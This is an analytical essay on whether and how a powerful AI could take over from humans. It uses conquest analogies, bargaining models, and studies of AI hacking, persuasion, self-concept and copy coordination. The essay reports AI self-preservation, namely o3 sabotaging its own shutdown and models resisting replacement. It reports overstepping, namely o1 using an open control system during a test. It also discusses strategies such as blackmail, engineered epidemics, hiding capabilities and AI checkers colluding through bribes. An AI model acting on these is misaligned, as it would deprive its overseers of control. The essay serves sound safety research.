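The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are the best-known cases of a small force defeating a much larger society. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about five hundred soldiers. Two years later he captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, one of the largest cities in the world. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca, with an Inca army of tens of thousands camped nearby.

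The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the people they conquered, so these cases can't show that the more intelligent side wins. They are useful because the Spaniards had better weapons and knowledge their opponents lacked, and MIRI expects an AI to have the same advantages.

The Spaniards' technology worked best in the open and when they attacked by surprise. Steel swords, armour and horses let a few of them kill many people with little risk to themselves, and at Cajamarca they killed thousands of Atahualpa's mostly unarmed attendants in an afternoon. The technology was much less effective in a hostile city such as Tenochtitlan, where the Aztecs drove Cortés out in the summer of 1520 and killed hundreds of his men in one night.

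Smallpox then weakened the Aztecs in a way that Spanish weapons had not. It reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. Most Spaniards were immune because they had already had it. In Peru, an epidemic that may also have been smallpox probably killed Atahualpa's father. When Pizarro arrived some years later, Atahualpa had only just won the civil war that followed his father's death. The Spaniards had not planned these epidemics, but an AI with access to a laboratory might start one deliberately.

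Allies provided most of the soldiers. Tlaxcala, a state that had long been at war with the Aztecs, fought Cortés at first and then joined him. Its people sheltered his army after the defeat of 1520, when they could have destroyed it. About nine hundred Spaniards took part in the final siege of Tenochtitlan, alongside tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other local troops. These allies did not foresee that Spain would rule them too. Pizarro likewise recruited both peoples who resented Inca rule and supporters of the side that had lost the civil war.

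Cortés also took the Aztec emperor Moctezuma hostage. Pizarro knew about this when he planned to seize Atahualpa, who probably knew nothing of events in Mexico. Atahualpa's subjects kept obeying his orders while the Spaniards held him, and they brought gold and silver for his ransom. Pizarro could use Atahualpa's authority without winning the people's trust himself. An AI might similarly use an official's authority by blackmailing or impersonating the official.

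It is hard to say which of these advantages mattered most. The retreat from Tenochtitlan suggests that technology alone wasn't enough, but Pizarro needed few allies to win at Cajamarca. Famous conquests are also a biased sample because they leave out failures. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about three hundred men, and only four survived. The Mapuche in southern Chile killed a Spanish governor in 1553 and kept much of their land for another three centuries.

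Cortés's need for Tlaxcalan allies supports the critics who think power comes from cooperation. It also shows that an outsider can get cooperation quickly when the locals are divided, as humans are. If an AI could run thousands of copies of itself, it would need human allies less than Cortés needed the Tlaxcalans, but it would still need people to do physical work until it had robots.

### Breaking into a computer network

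Hacking would let an AI gain resources without anyone's trust. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports how three OpenAI models did against Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The network's designers had reviewed its security and not deliberately added any vulnerabilities.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network on all twelve attempts without human help, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded eleven times before an unrelated fault stopped its last run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Earlier in the year, the AI Security Institute had found that only Claude Mythos Preview could finish an easier network, in three of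 ten attempts.

*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer". GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, so its true success rate is unlikely to be below about 78 per cent. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that results can change suddenly once a model is good enough to overcome the hardest obstacle, so past failures are a poor guide to what the next model can do.

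The test made the attack easier than it would be in reality. Thesis9 noted that the network had no security team, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards. The missing safeguards matter least here, because an AI that had escaped with its own weights might not have any. The lack of a security team matters much more, because a team could notice the intrusion and disconnect the machines, and the test can't show how often it would do so in time.

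The result supports MIRI's claim that intelligence can overcome some real barriers, and the attack took hours instead of weeks. But the model had instructions to attack, so the test doesn't show whether it would attack on its own initiative. Controlling a company's computers also doesn't guarantee control of the company, because its staff can refuse strange orders and its bank can freeze its accounts.

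### Persuading people

The objection that power depends on cooperation is weaker if an AI can persuade people to help it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat of about 15 minutes with a partner who argued for it. Nobody told them whether the partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

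| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion, compared with the control group | Further points the AI moved it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. Many later trained against the AI that had beaten them, but it still outdid them by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and professional fundraisers by 7 pence.

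The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more and writing faster. It sent messages of about 294 words almost instantly, while the trained debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over the debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true. These results support the part of MIRI's account that depends on speed, but they don't show that the AI had discovered a deeper way to control people.

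The effects also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, and each could give away at most £1. People might be harder to persuade when a large sum is at stake or when they have reason to distrust the persuader.

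It is also difficult to get people into such a conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to spend the next eight weeks arguing against the user's opinion on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used a normal chatbot, and some of them then had one conversation in which it openly tried to change their minds.

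The covert arguments moved support for the policy by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. On a fuller scale, however, covert persuasion had a small effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's, that was unlikely to be due to chance.

One reason was that 40 per cent of people in the covert group never saw the message, even after Velez and colleagues added features to encourage talk about the economy. This explains only part of the difference, because the estimated effect on people who did see the message was still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users were also slightly more likely to think the covert chatbot was biased, and less willing to keep using it.

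The experiment could understate what a determined AI could do. Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot restrained instructions and used models without special training in persuasion, and an AI that planned for years could build more trust than a chatbot did in a month. The experiment could also overstate the danger, because they chose an issue few people have firm views on and paid participants to use the chatbot often. A 1-point shift could still decide a close election if one company's chatbot reached most voters.

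An AI trying to take over might need only one engineer willing to copy a file, or one laboratory worker willing to fill an unusual order, rather than a change in public opinion. It could approach many people until someone agreed, though any of them might report it. Average persuasion effects among thousands of volunteers are a poor guide to how easily the most persuadable person in a laboratory could be persuaded.

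## When a stronger agent would rather seize than trade

An AI that could take what humans own would still have to decide whether taking it was better than paying for it. States face a similar choice when they want each other's territory. Political scientists often analyse that choice with the bargaining model of war, which James Fearon set out in 1995 and Goldstein applies to AI. Wars destroy things, so in this model, two sides that can roughly predict how a war would end can divide the prize accordingly without fighting, and share what the war would have destroyed.

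### How much the weaker side can keep

Let the prize be everything the AI and humans are competing for, and set its value at 1. If the AI has a chance p of winning a war and would lose value c by fighting, whether or not it won, seizure is worth p − c to it on average. It will accept any deal that gives it at least that much. Humans can therefore keep at most 1 − p + c without giving it a reason to attack.

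With p = 0.5 and c = 0.2, seizure is worth 0.3 to the AI, so humans can keep up to 0.7. With p = 0.99 and c = 0.01, seizure is worth 0.98, so humans can keep at most 0.02.

These are upper limits, and humans might have to settle for less. They will accept anything better than fighting, which is worth their chance of winning minus their losses from the war. If humans would also lose 0.2 from a war between equals, they would accept any share above 0.3. A deal could then leave them with any share between 0.3 and 0.7, which is the bargaining range. In the unequal case, humans have only a 0.01 chance of winning, and their losses from a war would probably outweigh that chance. An AI that bargained hard could get them to accept almost nothing.

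So the model allows peace even when the gap is very large, but the weaker side's terms get worse as the gap grows. As p approaches 1 and c approaches 0, the most that humans can keep approaches 0. For this reason, Goldstein doesn't apply the model to AIs dramatically stronger than humanity. He compares them to people stepping on anthills, who lose nothing noticeable in the conflict.

How bad these terms are also depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is the Sun's entire energy output, a 2 per cent share is about 44 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Humans could live very well on that, although they would have no say over the other 98 per cent.

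Both sides also have to roughly agree on how likely each is to win. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. The AI puts its own chance of winning at 0.9, but humans put it at 0.5. The AI won't accept less than 0.8 and humans won't accept less than 0.4, which adds up to more than the whole prize. They would fight, even though several deals would have been better for both than war.

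Goldstein thinks this kind of disagreement is especially likely between humans and AIs. Test scores don't translate into chances of victory, humans and AIs have never fought a war, and some weapons that kill people are harmless to machines. He also expects humans to be overconfident, because many assume AIs will always be docile.

A large capability gap should make the winner of a conflict easier to predict, but only if both sides know about it. An AI that had hidden its abilities couldn't reveal them to get better terms without giving people a reason to shut it down while they still could. If it kept them hidden, humans might refuse a deal they would have accepted had they known how strong it was.

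### What a failed attempt would cost

The model so far assumes that an AI that loses a war gets nothing and loses only c, the losses from fighting. In reality, people would probably delete or retrain it, and it would lose whatever it already had. If f is this extra loss, seizure is worth p − c − (1 − p)f. The table compares an AI with no extra loss from failing (f = 0) with one whose extra loss equals the value of the whole prize (f = 1).

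| Chance of winning (p) | Cost of war (c) | Most humans can keep if f = 0 | Most humans can keep if f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Everything |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |

At even odds, the risk of failure makes an attack worse than getting nothing. With a 99 per cent chance of winning, that risk hardly matters unless the AI considers failure far worse than success is good. An AI that considered failure 50 times as bad as success was good would value an attack at those odds at only 0.48.

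This is why it matters that classic arguments about AI risk assume an easy takeover, as Carlsmith observed. In his framework, an AI would rationally attempt a takeover only if it could make and carry out long plans and cared about results far enough in the future. An AI that only wants to bring someone coffee within five minutes has no use for a takeover that takes a year. The AI's incentives must also favour the attempt, which depends on how much it would value success, how likely success is, how bad failure would be, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, and how well it could do peacefully.

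If takeover is almost certain to succeed, most of these considerations stop mattering. Carlsmith recalls an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which an AI tasked with making at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has made one. The AI gains very little from this, so the story makes sense only if it risks and gives up almost nothing by taking over.

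When takeover is easy, the AI's inhibitions are also less likely to prevent it. An AI that won't lie but has many ways to take over could choose one that involves no lying. If its only plan required deceiving its developers and breaking into data centres, a fairly crude aversion to deception and hacking might be enough to stop it.

Whether training can reliably produce such aversions is an open question. An AI that refused to kill might still build one that would. But arguments about an AI with a 99.99 per cent chance of success don't show how one with a 70 per cent chance would choose.

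### Whether weak humans are worth robbing

Barnett expects that an AI would usually do better to buy what it wanted even if it could win a war, because wars use up resources and the AI might lose. He also argues that weak humans would be easy to defeat but would pose little threat, so the AI would gain little by defeating them.

Critics reply that an AI would lose very little in a war on Earth compared with the future it would win. Suppose a war set the AI back 50 years. The Sun will shine for roughly another five billion years, so an AI that valued every year equally would lose only about one part in 100 million of the Sun's remaining energy.

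That small loss is still about 22 times what the AI would gain by taking all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Any delay of more than about two and a quarter years would outweigh that gain. Barnett therefore has the better argument if the AI is already free to expand into space and a war would delay it. The critics have the better argument if humans could stop the AI from expanding, because then nearly the whole future is at stake, or if a war on Earth wouldn't disturb what the AI was doing elsewhere.

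The critics also reply that humans are dangerous to the AI because they could build another AI with different goals. If leaving humans free meant a 1 per cent chance that a rival would later take half of everything, the AI's expected loss would be 0.5 per cent of the future. That is about 11 million times the value of Earth's sunlight, so the AI would have a strong reason to act even against people who owned almost nothing.

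This argument is the best answer to Barnett. But the AI could remove the danger by taking control of chip factories and data centres, without killing anyone or taking their farms, so the argument is a better reason to expect humans to lose control than to expect them to die. It is also weaker if many powerful AIs already exist, because one more would make less difference.

### Contracts as a reason for peace

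Barnett takes it for granted that AIs would be able to own things and sell their work. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, examine what happens if they can't. Under current law an AI is its developer's property. A developer that finds its AI has the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the police and courts will back the developer. An AI that expects this has a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these illustrative payoffs:

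| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **The AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI and humans each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two sides acting in their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

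Some obvious remedies don't help. Threatening to punish the AI adds no deterrence, because it already expects people to shut it down. A legal right not to be deleted would benefit the AI only at humans' expense, so the AI would have reason to doubt that humans would keep respecting that right. The two sides also couldn't make an enforceable contract not to fight, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

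But courts could enforce small contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing power, then make many more such deals. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, which is more than it could have got by attacking. Salib and Goldstein also propose property and tort rights, without which people could take the AI's earnings or damage the AI.

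Peace and war are then both stable outcomes, because a side that expects the other to attack still does better by attacking first. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting these rights early, while AIs are weak, to show that humans intend to trade. They would not grant AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. Those rights would let AIs become stronger quickly or make their strength harder to judge.

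Governments might undermine the arrangement by taxing away what AIs earned, since AIs could own a great deal without having a vote. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and non-citizens can't vote in national elections either, yet governments rarely tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless. Such taxes would destroy the trade that made the rights useful. But AIs might eventually own most of a country's wealth, which foreign companies don't.

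Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, researchers gave randomly chosen Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, and those people became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, the two sides were groups of humans who could hurt each other and produce things the other side wanted. The findings are therefore good evidence about agents of comparable strength, but much weaker evidence about an AI that could win easily.

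### The same game with a much stronger AI

The model ignores the possibility that an AI may prefer a gain now to a gain later, or may doubt that trade will continue. Salib and Goldstein write that allowing for this would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But if the AI discounts future trades steeply enough, no number of trades would be enough. If each trade is worth a fraction r less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/r, which is more than 5,000 only if r is below 0.06 per cent. An AI that trades every day could therefore discount the future by about 20 per cent a year and still prefer peace, but one that trades once a month could discount it by only about 0.7 per cent.

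The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 no matter how much it has already earned. An AI that could keep its earnings might trade until humans had nothing left worth buying, and then attack.

If the AI became so strong that humans could neither defeat it nor destroy anything it wanted, it could take the whole 6,000 that the two sides started with. Trade would then have to bring it more than 6,000, which is only slightly harder because it takes 2,001 trades instead of 1,667. The bigger difficulty is that a trade with humans may no longer be worth 3 to such an AI. If it is worth 0.003, the AI needs more than two million trades, and r has to be below 0.00005 per cent.

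Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails for an arbitrarily powerful AI, but they think the AI would have to be extremely powerful. It would need weapons that cost almost nothing, leave valuable resources intact and work too quickly for humans to respond, even by destroying what they were about to lose.

This requirement is too strict. The AI has reason to attack if war would leave it better off than trading would, even if the war causes losses. In the paper's own game, a successful surprise attack destroys 1,000 of the 6,000 at stake and is still the AI's best move if there is no trade.

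Their suggestions for making an attack less attractive are more promising. Even an off switch that worked only some of the time would lower p, and a system that wrecked the world's most advanced chip factories after a takeover would raise c. If p = 0.99 and c = 0.01, a credible threat to destroy another 30 per cent of the prize would let humans keep up to 0.32 instead of 0.02. Losing the factories might harm humans much less than AIs, since most ordinary computing uses other chips. But the threat would be less reliable against a very capable AI, the kind humans would most need to deter, because it might disable the system first or secretly build its own factories.

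### Comparative advantage and its limits

If the losses from fighting no longer deter a stronger AI from attacking humans, peace depends on whether humans have anything it would want to trade for. The theory of comparative advantage suggests they might. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because the gains depend on what each gives up to produce a good. The party that gives up less has a comparative advantage in that good.

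Suppose an AI can make 1,000 chips or 1,000 meals a day, and a human can make 1 chip or 4 meals. The AI needs 4 meals a day for people who work for it. If it makes them itself, it gives up 4 chips. The human gives up only 1 chip to make them. If the human cooks and the AI makes chips, together they produce 3 more chips a day than they would separately. If the AI trades 2 chips for the 4 meals, it ends up with 2 more chips than if it had made the meals itself, and the human ends up with 1 more than if they had made a chip.

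So the AI gains from trading with a human who is far worse at both jobs. But it gains at most 3 chips a day, even if it keeps the whole surplus. If it could make 10 chips a day on the human's land, it would gain more by seizing the land, provided it lost less than 7 chips a day in doing so.

The human could also rent the land to the AI. At a rent of 4 chips a day, the human would earn twice as much as by cooking, and the AI would still gain 6. The AI would then do better by seizing the land only if that cost less than 4 chips a day. Humans with something to rent out are therefore safer than humans who can only work, but they can't charge more than it would cost the AI to take the land.

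Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, makes the same objection to people who rely on comparative advantage. He argues that the theorem assumes everyone's labour goes on existing. It doesn't guarantee that a horse's work will pay for its hay, or that Europeans would have gained more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land.

He adds that the buyer must have no cheaper source. Bernard Arnault might get $77 worth of pleasure from a biscuit, but he wouldn't pay $77 for one when he could buy it elsewhere for much less. Similarly, an AI would never pay a human more than a machine would cost to do the same job.

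Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful. They agree that comparative advantage guarantees nothing, and they ask what an AI would be short of. An AI wouldn't be short of time, because it can run more copies of itself. If it is short of chips, people are useful to it, because they can save it some computing power by looking after its servers and don't need advanced chips to live. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy. It would then have reason to take over the power supply and, in Salib and Goldstein's words, "let humans starve in the dark", because it could do the same work with less energy than a human needs.

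They suggest that greater capability might solve this problem, because a more capable AI could build fusion reactors and end its energy shortage. It might, but such an AI could probably also build robots to maintain its servers. It would then compare the resources a robot and a human each need, including land and energy. Humans could keep some jobs for a long time if good robots were hard to build. In the long run, comparative advantage protects humans only if the AI has no more valuable use for any of the resources that keep them alive.

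### Why humans don't trade with ants

People who expect AIs to ignore humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace replies that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, looking for leaks behind walls and keeping other insects away from crops. She estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5. A human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

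People couldn't get this work by force, because killing the ants wouldn't clean the floor. Grace thinks people don't trade for it because they can't explain to ants what they want or what they would offer in return. An AI could explain both to humans. Even if human speech seemed very crude to it, a simple offer such as "move out of the way and we won't hurt you" could benefit both sides.

Grace is probably right about why humans don't trade with ants, but this doesn't show that AIs would trade with humans for long. Ants would be useful trading partners because they can do things that people can't. Grace accepts that humans might eventually have no such advantage over AIs, though she thinks humans might still have many niche uses when AIs first become very powerful.

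Critics of her argument say that trade with ants would need more than communication. The ants would also have to keep their promises and work reliably, and there would have to be no cheaper technology for the job. If someone invented a tiny robot that cleaned the cafeteria for $1 a day, the ants would lose the work even if they could communicate well.

The simplest deal with ants would have them leave the house. If poison costs $20, a colony that could talk might offer to leave for $1, which would save the householder $19. But the householder could threaten to use the poison, and ants that believed the threat would leave for nothing. In the bargaining model, this agreement is at the bottom of the range, where the weaker side gets only its life. Some humans would accept such terms, while others would refuse and resort to sabotage, which would make threats less attractive to the stronger side.

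### Whether an AI would leave Earth its sunlight

Yudkowsky compared Earth's sunlight to $77 of Bernard Arnault's fortune in reply to people who say that AIs will leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so big. Arnault can't afford to buy everything that sells for $77, so he needs a reason to buy any particular thing. Similarly, an AI that didn't care about anything on Earth would have no reason to let Earth keep its sunlight.

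This answers the argument from size, but only if the AI can refuse humans their sunlight without risk or loss. Suppose the AI could have all the rest of the Sun's energy in peace and would have to fight for Earth's share. Fighting would be worthwhile only if the chance of defeat and the losses from the war together came to less than one part in 2.2 billion, and hardly any plan is that safe. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on the AI having already made humans unable to resist, perhaps to stop them from building a rival. It could then take the sunlight without further risk.

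Yudkowsky's argument also assumes an AI that wants more energy than it could get without taking Earth's. He expects such AIs because companies profit from AIs that don't give up. His example is OpenAI's o1, released in 2024. During a security test, OpenAI asked o1 to break into a program and find hidden text, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model searched the network, found a control system that OpenAI had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text.

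This is good evidence that training on hard problems makes models persistent, but weaker evidence that they will want unlimited resources, since o1 had a definite task and finished it. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments are also weak on why AIs would want unlimited resources. Companies want AIs that can pursue a goal such as making a profit for months or years, but having such a goal doesn't give an AI a reason to care about the whole future of the universe.

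Yudkowsky replies that not every AI has to be ambitious. Some people stop working once they have made a million dollars, but others keep going and build business empires. If developers keep making new AIs, one that wants everything may be enough. In a world of many AIs, however, it would be enough only if the less ambitious ones did not stop it.

### An AI that cares slightly about humans

All these calculations count only what humans can sell or destroy, but an AI might also place some value on their survival. A small value would be enough, because the AI would give up so little by leaving people alone. If taking Earth's sunlight would raise its income by half a billionth, the AI would leave the sunlight alone as long as it valued people's survival slightly more than that extra income.

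Some researchers think this much kindness is fairly likely. Humans mostly care about other things, but they spend something on protecting weaker creatures, arguably more than a millionth of what they have. AIs that learned from human writing might pick up some of the same concern. A millionth of the Sun's output is about 2,200 times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

A trillionth of the Sun's output could be enough to keep people alive. Yudkowsky calculates that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, and a trillionth of the Sun's output is nearly 500 times that. But it is only 1/450 of the sunlight that Earth now receives. An AI that left humans only this much power would cover the Sun and keep people alive by artificial means, while Earth's forests and oceans went dark.

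How much an AI spends on humans depends both on how much it cares about them and on whether extra resources become less valuable to its other projects. Suppose one trillionth of its concern is for humans and the rest is for its own projects. If each extra unit of energy is worth as much to its projects as the last, it will spend everything on them and nothing on humans. If extra energy becomes less and less useful, it will eventually do better by spending some on humans. For example, if the value of each use grows with the logarithm of the energy spent on it, the AI will spend exactly one trillionth of its energy on humans. Slight kindness helps humans most if the AI's other wants can be at least partly satisfied.

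An AI's kindness could fail to protect humans in other ways. An AI might kill many people during a takeover it would have preferred to carry out peacefully. Several AIs might each care a little about people but fail to agree on which of them should give up space or resources for humans. Human kindness is a mixed precedent, since people have treated animals and one another with great cruelty as well as great care.

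An AI might also care about humans without caring about what they want. Humans liked wolves enough to feed and shelter them for thousands of years, and bred them into dogs. An AI that liked some human qualities and found others inconvenient could do something similar to people.

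## Whether several AIs would include humans in their agreements

An AI with rivals might still have reason to protect humans who had little to sell and could do little damage. If two AIs were closely matched, each would want humans on its side, and humans could ask for safety and property rights in return. But if the AIs preferred to deal with one another, the number of AIs would make little difference to humans. It also isn't obvious which AIs would count as separate parties.

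### What counts as one agent

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which someone lets Claude fix a slow internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on a GPT model, and works with a group of small, cheap Qwen agents that probe nearby access points. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The eighteen Claudes might count as one agent, since they started out identical, or as eighteen, since each had its own task and memory. The GPT and Qwen systems might be separate agents or parts of the same one.

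Arbel and colleagues decide whom the law should punish by looking at goals. In their example, Anna and Betty are twins, and Anna gets the blame whenever either of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes while Betty keeps committing them. Only punishing both will deter them, so the law should treat them as one agent.

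The same test helps predict alliances. Copies of an AI that care only about results in the world, such as how many paperclips exist, have nothing to bargain over. Copies can be rivals if each one's goals refer to itself, which philosophers call indexical goals. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it, and an AI trained to be helpful might similarly want to be the one that helps.

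In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith adds shared history to the test. He counts several running AIs as one agent if they work towards the same impartial goals and belong to the same lineage, which includes any successors that an AI trains to share its goals. AIs from two laboratories that happened to have the same goals would still count as two agents, like two friends with the same altruistic values. They might cooperate just as closely, but they would first have to find out that they shared those goals.

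By either test, a developer's whole fleet is one agent only if its goals are the same throughout. Even a single model may not have one set of goals. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses evidence that activity inside a model moves to a different region when the model takes on a different character, or persona. One mind might therefore be the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, or all the machinery in a model that produces that persona wherever it appears. If a model's goals depend on its persona, two copies of it could be on opposite sides, and one copy could change sides halfway through a conversation.

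### Whether copies would act together

Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster, thinks there may never be rival factions of AIs, because the AIs might have similar values. They might all be copies of one base model, or come from different models that developers trained in similar ways.

Barnett disagrees. He expects several competing projects, and points out that developers adapt even a single model to different jobs, so its versions differ. He also sees no strong reason for copies to side with one another automatically, because their goals may be indexical. For example, two copies that act for the buyer and the seller of a house have the same weights, but each has the goal of getting its own client a better price.

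Whether a model sees its copies as itself may depend on what its developer tells it. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. The dialogues taught some versions that "I" meant their weights, and others that it meant their goals, preferences, model family or a single running process. The dialogues contained no wishes, plans or value judgements.

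Hao and Ho then told each version about an identical deployment running elsewhere and asked whether that deployment was the same self. They also asked whether the model would approve of being shut down and replaced by that deployment or by an unrelated one.

| What the model learned that it was | Says the identical deployment is itself | Approves replacement by the identical deployment | Approves replacement by an unrelated one |
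|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original models) | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Its goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Its model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| One running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

A developer that feared an alliance of copies could therefore train its model to identify with a single running process. But the versions that identified this way were also the least willing to be shut down, so the training would divide the copies but make each one more resistant. These findings come from answers to hypothetical multiple-choice questions, and a model that calls a copy "me" might not join it in a risky plan.

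Arbel and colleagues also cite some behavioural evidence from tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that no other copy existed and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. The warning may also have increased resistance simply by making shutdown sound more serious.

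Even copies with the same goal can get in one another's way. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents running on the same model each chose which resource to request, and together they could complete up to eight jobs. Groups running on a model called Sol completed 6 jobs on average. The average fell to 5.1 when every agent in a group also saw the same number, and rose to 7.3 when each saw a different number. Agents with identical information tend to make the same choice, and the different numbers gave them a way to spread out. Groups running on Gemini also did best with different numbers, though Haiku agents all made the same choice regardless. Copies conspiring together would face this problem too, but they could probably solve it just as easily.

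### Why twenty superintelligences might leave humans out

AIs with different goals would have to make deals. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences that each want something different, and thinks the natural outcome is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". He argues that a promise is useful only to someone who can tell whether the other party will keep it. Very capable AIs could reason about one another's code, or about what it probably contains, and work out which promises the others would keep. Yudkowsky thinks humans couldn't take part because they can't reason reliably about such code.

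He expects the same thing to happen when people use one AI to check another. Suppose an AI that secretly wants staples designs a microscopic machine, and an AI that secretly wants paperclips checks the design. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a reason to approve the design, even if the two AIs have never exchanged a message. The designer could also hide code in the design for a new superintelligence that would visibly divide the universe between the two AIs.

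Humans would have trouble offering a better deal. Suppose the checker values the whole universe at 1, half of it at 0.5, and its reward for honest work at 0.01. It then gains by approving the design if it thinks the plan has more than a 2 per cent chance of working. If humans could impose a penalty of 0.5 when the plan failed, that chance would have to be above 51 per cent. The bribe therefore works best on an AI that has little to lose, and it doesn't work on one that only wants to do its current job well and places no value on a share of the universe.

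Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of Quora, asked Yudkowsky on Twitter why many AIs couldn't keep one another in check and so keep the law working. Yudkowsky replied that the AIs would have a balance of power that didn't include humans. D'Angelo compared the AIs to prosecutors and defence lawyers, who share a jargon and deal with one another far more often than with any one client. He said these lawyers could collude against their clients, but the system mostly works. Yudkowsky answered that all the lawyers together couldn't casually exterminate everyone else.

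D'Angelo said that lawyers wouldn't want to do that even if they could. Yudkowsky agreed but said that nobody had solved the problem of building even one AI with such scruples.

The comparison is closer if it includes the police and the army as well as the lawyers. Together these groups could overpower everyone else. In most countries they don't, partly because their families and friends are among the people they would have to attack. AIs would have no such ties unless their developers had managed to make them care about people.

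Yudkowsky's argument about promises works only if AIs are much better at checking one another than humans are at checking them. In 2026 nobody could reliably read a model's goals from its weights, and companies kept their best models' weights secret from rivals. People make deals without reading minds by watching what the other side does, asking for deposits and starting with small transactions. An AI could similarly offer humans something they could check, such as control over chips that it needed. This would work less well if the AI could easily take the chips back, so humans would need to be strong enough to keep them.

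### The colonial comparison

Kokotajlo thinks that AIs could exclude humans even without reading one another's code. European empires fought one another constantly but still divided much of the world between them. He compares Hanson's argument about AI to that of an imagined Native American prophet, who would have been disastrously wrong to argue that whatever laws kept the peace among Europeans would protect his people too.

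The Boxer Rebellion of 1900, one of Kokotajlo's examples, shows that the empires needed little in common to cooperate. Eight powers sent troops to China to put it down together, though most of them were at war with one another by the end of 1914.

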